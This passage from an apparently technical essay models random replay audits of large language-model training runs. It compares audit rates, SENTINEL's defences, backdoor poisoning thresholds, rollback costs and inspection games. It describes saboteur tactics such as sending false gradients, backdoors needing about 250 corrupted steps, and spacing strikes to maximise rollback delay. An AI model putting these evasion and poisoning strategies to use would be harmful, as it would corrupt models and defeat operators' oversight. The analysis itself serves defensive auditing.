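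The form of the error can provide some evidence of whether a fault or an attacker caused it. In another faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues found groups of four consecutive wrong numbers in a regular pattern and traced them to a single processing unit. A gradient that matches a different batch of data would be much harder to explain as a fault. An attacker could imitate a hardware pattern, but would then have less freedom to choose a harmful change.

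Hardware faults should rarely cause mismatches in a random audit. At the rate Lei and colleagues measured in production, a 54-day run on 16,000 GPUs would have about 11 incidents of silent data corruption. If each incident corrupted a single worker-step, an audit of 1% of worker-steps would find about 0.1 of them on average. The true number could be higher, because a faulty GPU may corrupt several steps and some faults go unnoticed. Still, mismatches on several machines in one run would be hard to attribute to independent hardware faults, and would point to a software bug or an attack.

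An operator can respond to a mismatch by removing the machine and rolling back the run, without knowing the cause. The cause matters more when the auditor wants to accuse a contractor or another country of cheating, and a single mismatch that nobody can reproduce is weak evidence for such an accusation.

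## How much damage fits between audits, and what audit rate that justifies

Dolatabadi and colleagues object to random sampling because some attacks can damage a model within a few iterations. At a 1% audit rate, a saboteur who corrupts every step completes an average of 99 steps before an audit catches one, which is more than enough for such an attack.

If an attack of that strength shows in the training loss, the operator can notice it and go back to an earlier checkpoint. A weaker attack may not show, but if it has to continue for many steps, the audit has many chances to find it. An attack that did its damage in a few steps without showing in the loss could escape both checks.

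### A run of 100,000 steps

Suppose a run occupies 16,384 GPUs for 60 days and takes 100,000 steps. It uses 23.6 million GPU-hours, or 236 per step, and each step lasts about 52 seconds. For four audit rates *q*, the table shows the GPU-hours used by replays and the chance of catching at least one of *k* corrupted steps, which is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

| Audit rate | GPU-hours for replays | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
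|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23,600 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 236,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 2.36 million | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | over 99.999% |
| 100% | 23.6 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These odds assume the attacker commits to each result before the auditor randomly selects steps to check, and that an honest machine outside the attacker's reach can reproduce the result exactly. The GPU-hour figures assume the auditor has the starting state of every selected step. They cover only the repeated arithmetic, not the throughput lost to saving those states and making the arithmetic repeatable.

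If the main cluster did the replays itself and had no idle time, a 1% audit would delay the end of the run by about 14 hours and a 10% audit by six days.

### Attacks that wreck a run quickly

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model of about 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps on 128 workers. Their system, SENTINEL, keeps a running average of the numbers that workers at each pipeline stage send, and flags any worker whose numbers stray too far from it. SENTINEL removes a worker after five flags or a single extreme deviation. About a quarter of the workers were malicious, and after the first 1,000 steps they began attacking in groups of six.

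Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. Four of the attacks gave these results:

| What the malicious workers sent | Final loss, no checks | Final loss, SENTINEL | Average steps before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in place of intermediate results | 7.78 | 3.83 | 6.5 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 7.3 |
| Noise within the normal range of the gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 | 211 |
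| Gradients with 1% of the signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | no bans |

A loss of 3.82 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 46 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.78 to choosing among about 2,400. In the worst case, where workers sent only zeros as intermediate results, the loss ended at 11.76, which is the same as guessing uniformly at random among 128,000 tokens.

Auditing 1% of worker-steps would take an average of 100 steps to expose a worker that falsified every result, whatever it sent. With six such workers, the auditor would catch the first after about 17 steps, but the rest would continue. The objection is therefore right about violent attacks, which SENTINEL stopped more than ten times as fast. For noise within the normal range, the audit would be about twice as fast as SENTINEL, which also missed a fifth of the attackers. The audit would also catch the workers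 that flipped signs, all of which SENTINEL missed.

Nothing stopped the attackers from continuing in the unprotected runs, so the final losses do not show how much harm a handful of steps can do. They do show that the violent attacks are easy to notice. An operator who sees the loss jump from 4 to 8 can replay the last 100 steps in full without waiting for a random audit. This 100% audit takes 23,600 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of the example run, and identifies every worker that sent a false result in those steps. Returning to a checkpoint from before them loses another hour and a half of training.

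An attacker with ten compromised workers could use them one after another. If each attack caused 100 steps of lost training and 100 steps of replay, the total would be 2,000 steps, a manageable 2% of the run.

The objection is stronger in the setting Dolatabadi and colleagues consider, where strangers contribute machines over the Internet. A banned attacker may return under a new name, and the operator has fewer trusted machines for replays. Their experiments also focus on attacks that disrupt training rather than backdoors, which are the most obvious candidate for sabotage that works quickly and is hard to notice.

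### Errors that hardly move the loss

Real hardware faults give some idea of how much silent corruption a model can tolerate. Ma and colleagues found that parameters drifted at a similar rate on most faulty machines, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. In one part of the model, the share of wrong numbers ranged across machines from less than one in ten billion to almost 3%.

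Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how quickly the two paths separate. If so, a large difference in the parameters is poor evidence of harm. The fine-tuned models support this. One scored zero after a late loss spike, but the others' answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more often than the answers of a model trained on the same data in a different order did. Changing the order altered 6.7% of the answers on one question-answering test.

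The failure shows that the timing of a loss spike matters. Two other machines also produced large spikes on the same test, but earlier in fine-tuning, and both models recovered.

The damage a faulty machine does also depends on how stable the run is. On twelve machines with real faults, training from scratch at a moderate learning rate ended with a loss at most 0.17% higher than on a healthy machine. At ten times that learning rate, five of the machines did clearly worse, and training diverged on one of them. When training at the higher rate started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 instead of from scratch, the loss was at most 0.05% higher.

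This supports half of the reply. Small accidental errors do little harm in most runs, even over thousands of steps. But a saboteur can choose the direction of each error, and so do more harm with errors of the same size. The evidence from faulty machines therefore gives only a lower limit on the harm quiet corruption can do.

### The cheapest audit rate

A higher audit rate takes more compute but lets fewer corrupted steps through. To find the best balance, let *T* be the number of steps in the run and *L* the number of steps of progress that the operator loses for each corrupted step the audit misses. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

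- An attacker is certainly present and strikes until caught.
- The first detection ends the attack.
- Every missed corrupted step does the same harm, and the harm adds up.
- The operator does not roll the run back.

The replays take *qT* steps' worth of compute. The auditor catches the attacker on the 1/*q*-th strike on average, so (1 − *q*)/*q* strikes get through. The expected total, measured in steps, is

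*qT* + *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*

Raising *q* slightly adds compute at the rate *T* and saves damage at the rate *L*/*q*². These are equal when *q* = √(*L*/*T*), which gives the lowest total, 2√(*LT*) − *L*. For the run of 100,000 steps, this gives:

| Steps lost per missed corrupted step (*L*) | Best audit rate | Total cost, share of the run | Total cost with a 1% audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
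| 10 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 6.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 19% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 53% | over 100% |

At the best audit rate, replays use about as much compute as the attacker destroys. The last column shows what happens if the operator misjudges the damage from each missed step. A 1% audit rate is ideal if each missed step destroys ten steps of progress, but if it destroys 1,000, the attacker wipes out as much progress as the whole run would make before the auditor catches them.

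Full duplication on independent machines adds 100% to the GPU-hours and lets nothing through, so the total compute lost to checking and damage equals one whole run. Auditing at the best rate always loses less than this, unless a single missed step destroys the entire run. However, this comparison favours sampling, because finding the best rate requires knowing *L*, the damage from one missed step, and the operator rarely does. At a fixed audit rate *q*, duplication loses less compute once *L* exceeds *qT*, which is 1,000 steps for a 1% audit and 10,000 for a 10% audit.

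Duplication that used less compute would lower the threshold. A scheme that added 14% to the GPU-hours would beat auditing at the best rate once *L* exceeded about 530 steps. SpareTrain reduced throughput by at most 14% in measurements, which makes a run about 16% longer and puts the threshold at about 720 steps. But SpareTrain covers only accidental faults, which probably set a run back by far fewer than 720 steps each, judging by the small effect most of the faulty machines had on training loss.

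Assuming that an attack is certain makes the best audit rate too high for most operators. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the expected damage is a hundredth as large, so the operator should replace *L* with *L*/100. For an attack that does 1,000 steps of damage per missed strike, the best audit rate then falls from 10% to 1%.

### How many steps a backdoor takes

Damage can appear suddenly instead of adding up step by step. A backdoor may need a certain number of corrupted steps before it works, and then it works completely. The best evidence on that number comes from poisoned training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever they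 saw a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked with 250 documents in models of every size, but not with 100. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model or the dataset. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number also hardly grew in fine-tuning, where Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

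The poisoning experiments changed the data but not the arithmetic, so a replay from the recorded batch would have matched. The number of poisoned examples is still a rough guide for audits, since a compromised worker could have a similar effect by sending false gradients. If 250 poisoned examples were spread at random over the 100,000 steps of the example run, nearly all would land in different steps. If a worker sent false gradients in that many steps, auditing 0.1% of steps at random would have a 22% chance of catching at least one, and auditing 1% would have a 92% chance.

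An attacker would prefer to corrupt fewer steps. Souly and colleagues also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and, for 100 steps, put large amounts of poisoned text into every step, every second step or every fifth step, so 100, 50 or 20 steps contained poison. If 20 corrupted steps were enough, a 1% audit would have only an 18% chance of catching the attacker, and a 90% chance would require an audit rate of 11%.

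When a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour, but they leave this for further study. If so, an attacker cannot keep reducing the number of corrupted steps by putting more poison into each one. The minimum number of steps might be lower for an attacker who can send any gradient, not just those that real text produces.

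The cost calculation changes when harm comes all at once. Suppose a backdoor needs *k* corrupted steps, makes the model worthless if the audit misses them all, and does no harm otherwise. The attacker gets one attempt. The expected cost is

*qT* + (1 − *q*)ᵏ*T*

which is lowest when 1 − *q* = *k*^(−1/(*k* − 1)).

| Corrupted steps needed | Best audit rate | Chance that the backdoor still succeeds | Total cost, share of the run |
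|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 30% |
| 20 | 15% | 4.3% | 19% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 250 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

If one corrupted step is enough for an attack to succeed, the two terms add up to *T* at every audit rate, so sampling saves nothing. If the attacker needs 250 corrupted steps, an audit rate of about 2% makes a successful attack very unlikely. The rates would be higher if a backdoored model could do more harm than the price of training a new one, and lower if the operator thought an attack unlikely.

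It is unclear how long such a backdoor would last. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last has reason to insert it late in the run, when less clean training remains.

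### Returning to a clean state

Both cost calculations leave out the rollback to a checkpoint from before the first corrupted step, which a patient saboteur can make very expensive.

Suppose the saboteur strikes once every *r* steps. On average, the auditor catches the 1/*q*-th strike, about *r*/*q* steps after the first. With a 1% audit and a strike at every step, the operator has to repeat 99 steps, or less than an hour and a half of training. With one strike every 100 steps, that rises to 9,900 steps, or six days. A 10% audit would reduce this to 900 steps, or 13 hours.

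Striking less often therefore lengthens the rollback. Each missed strike adds *r* steps to it, even if the strike didn't affect the model, so the earlier cost formula applies with *L* = *r*, as long as the run is long enough for the auditor to catch the saboteur well before the end. If the operator insists on a clean history, a saboteur who wants to cause delay can use any false number, whether or not it harms the model.

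Against a 1% audit rate, the saboteur's most effective plan is to strike about 180 times, once every 560 steps, from the start of the run. The auditor catches the saboteur before the run ends in 84% of cases. The operator loses an average of 30% of the run, or 18 days, if the other 16% of cases are counted as causing no delay.

Auditing more often hardly helps. At an audit rate of 10%, the saboteur can cause almost the same average delay with 18 strikes. Even at 50%, the saboteur needs only two strikes, one in the first step and one in the last. There is a 25% chance that the auditor misses the first and catches the second, which forces the operator to repeat the whole run. Only full duplication prevents this entirely, because it catches the first strike before it affects the model.

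The operator can learn more by investigating before rolling back. If the mismatch points to one worker, the auditor can replay that worker's share of all the earlier steps to find out when the attack began and how large each alteration was. Suppose the example run has 1,024 workers of 16 GPUs each, and the auditor finds the mismatch halfway through. One worker-step takes 0.23 GPU-hours, so replaying all 50,000 of that worker's earlier results takes about 11,500 GPU-hours, or 0.05% of the run. The replay also requires the starting parameters of every step, which take up a great deal of storage.

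The operator can then decide how far to roll back. A few small errors early in the run might do no more harm than the hardware faults that Ma and colleagues studied, and removing them may not be worth losing 18 days. But because someone placed the errors on purpose, even small ones could be a backdoor. A saboteur could easily delay the run if the operator always returned to a clean state, or leave lasting damage in the model if the operator never did. It therefore seems best not to announce a fixed rule for rollbacks, even if the audit rate is public.

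### Attackers who fear exposure

Publishing the audit rate can prevent some attacks. Since the 1960s, economists and mathematicians have analysed arms-control inspections as games between an inspector and an inspected party. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) emphasizes *leadership*, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The inspected party then knows how likely an inspection is but not when it will come.

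A potential saboteur can use the announced rate to work out whether an attack is worthwhile. Let the value of success be 1 and the cost of exposure be *b*. If the attack needs a single corrupted step, its expected value is

(1 − *q*) − *qb*

This is negative if *b* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. At an audit rate of 1%, exposure has to be 99 times as bad for the attacker as success is good. An attack that needs more corrupted steps is much easier to deter:

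| Corrupted steps needed | Cost of exposure that deters at a 1% audit rate | At a 10% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 times the value of success | 9 times |
| 10 | 9.5 times | 0.54 times |
| 100 | 0.58 times | less than 0.0001 times |

A contractor who would lose all future business, or a government that would face sanctions for breaking a treaty, might well give up an attack that needs 100 steps. An attacker with *b* = 0 loses nothing by trying, so it will attack at any audit rate below 100%.

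A published rate also deters less if the accused can blame a mismatch on faulty hardware. If only half of all detections lead to a penalty, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that can raise false alarms and argues that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspected party who knows the procedure in advance will still follow the rules.

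Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out what happens when inspections are limited. The inspector has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods, and the inspected party can see each inspection when it happens. The inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting in the same period, and the game ends there. Otherwise the inspected party keeps the reward and can violate again. The best probability of inspecting in the next period is

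*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. With one inspection, ten periods and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/11. If the inspection is still unused when two periods remain, the probability is 1/3.

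This formula doesn't depend on how many violations the other side has planned or on the reward for each, even if the rewards are very unequal. Von Stengel gives the example of a country that diverts nuclear material in several thefts, where the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. A backdoor that works only after the final corrupted step has the same structure. If the model applies, an auditor can choose the audit rate without knowing what the saboteur is building. But the result depends on a penalty that rises in proportion to the reward, and a worker who loses a contract loses the same amount whatever the sabotage was worth.

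If the inspector commits to these probabilities, the inspected party obeys the rules until the inspector has used the last inspection, after which nothing prevents violations. Choosing independently whether to audit each training step avoids this problem.

The model also shows that audits barely deter a saboteur who faces no penalty. With 1,000 inspections over 100,000 periods, an inspected party that plans a single violation can expect 99% of the reward. Against such an attacker, the operator's only option is to raise the audit rate where one corrupted step would do the most lasting harm. Replaying all of the last 1,000 steps would take 236,000 GPU-hours, as much as a 1% audit of the whole run. The attacker would then have to corrupt an earlier step and hope that the effect survived at least 1,000 steps of honest training.
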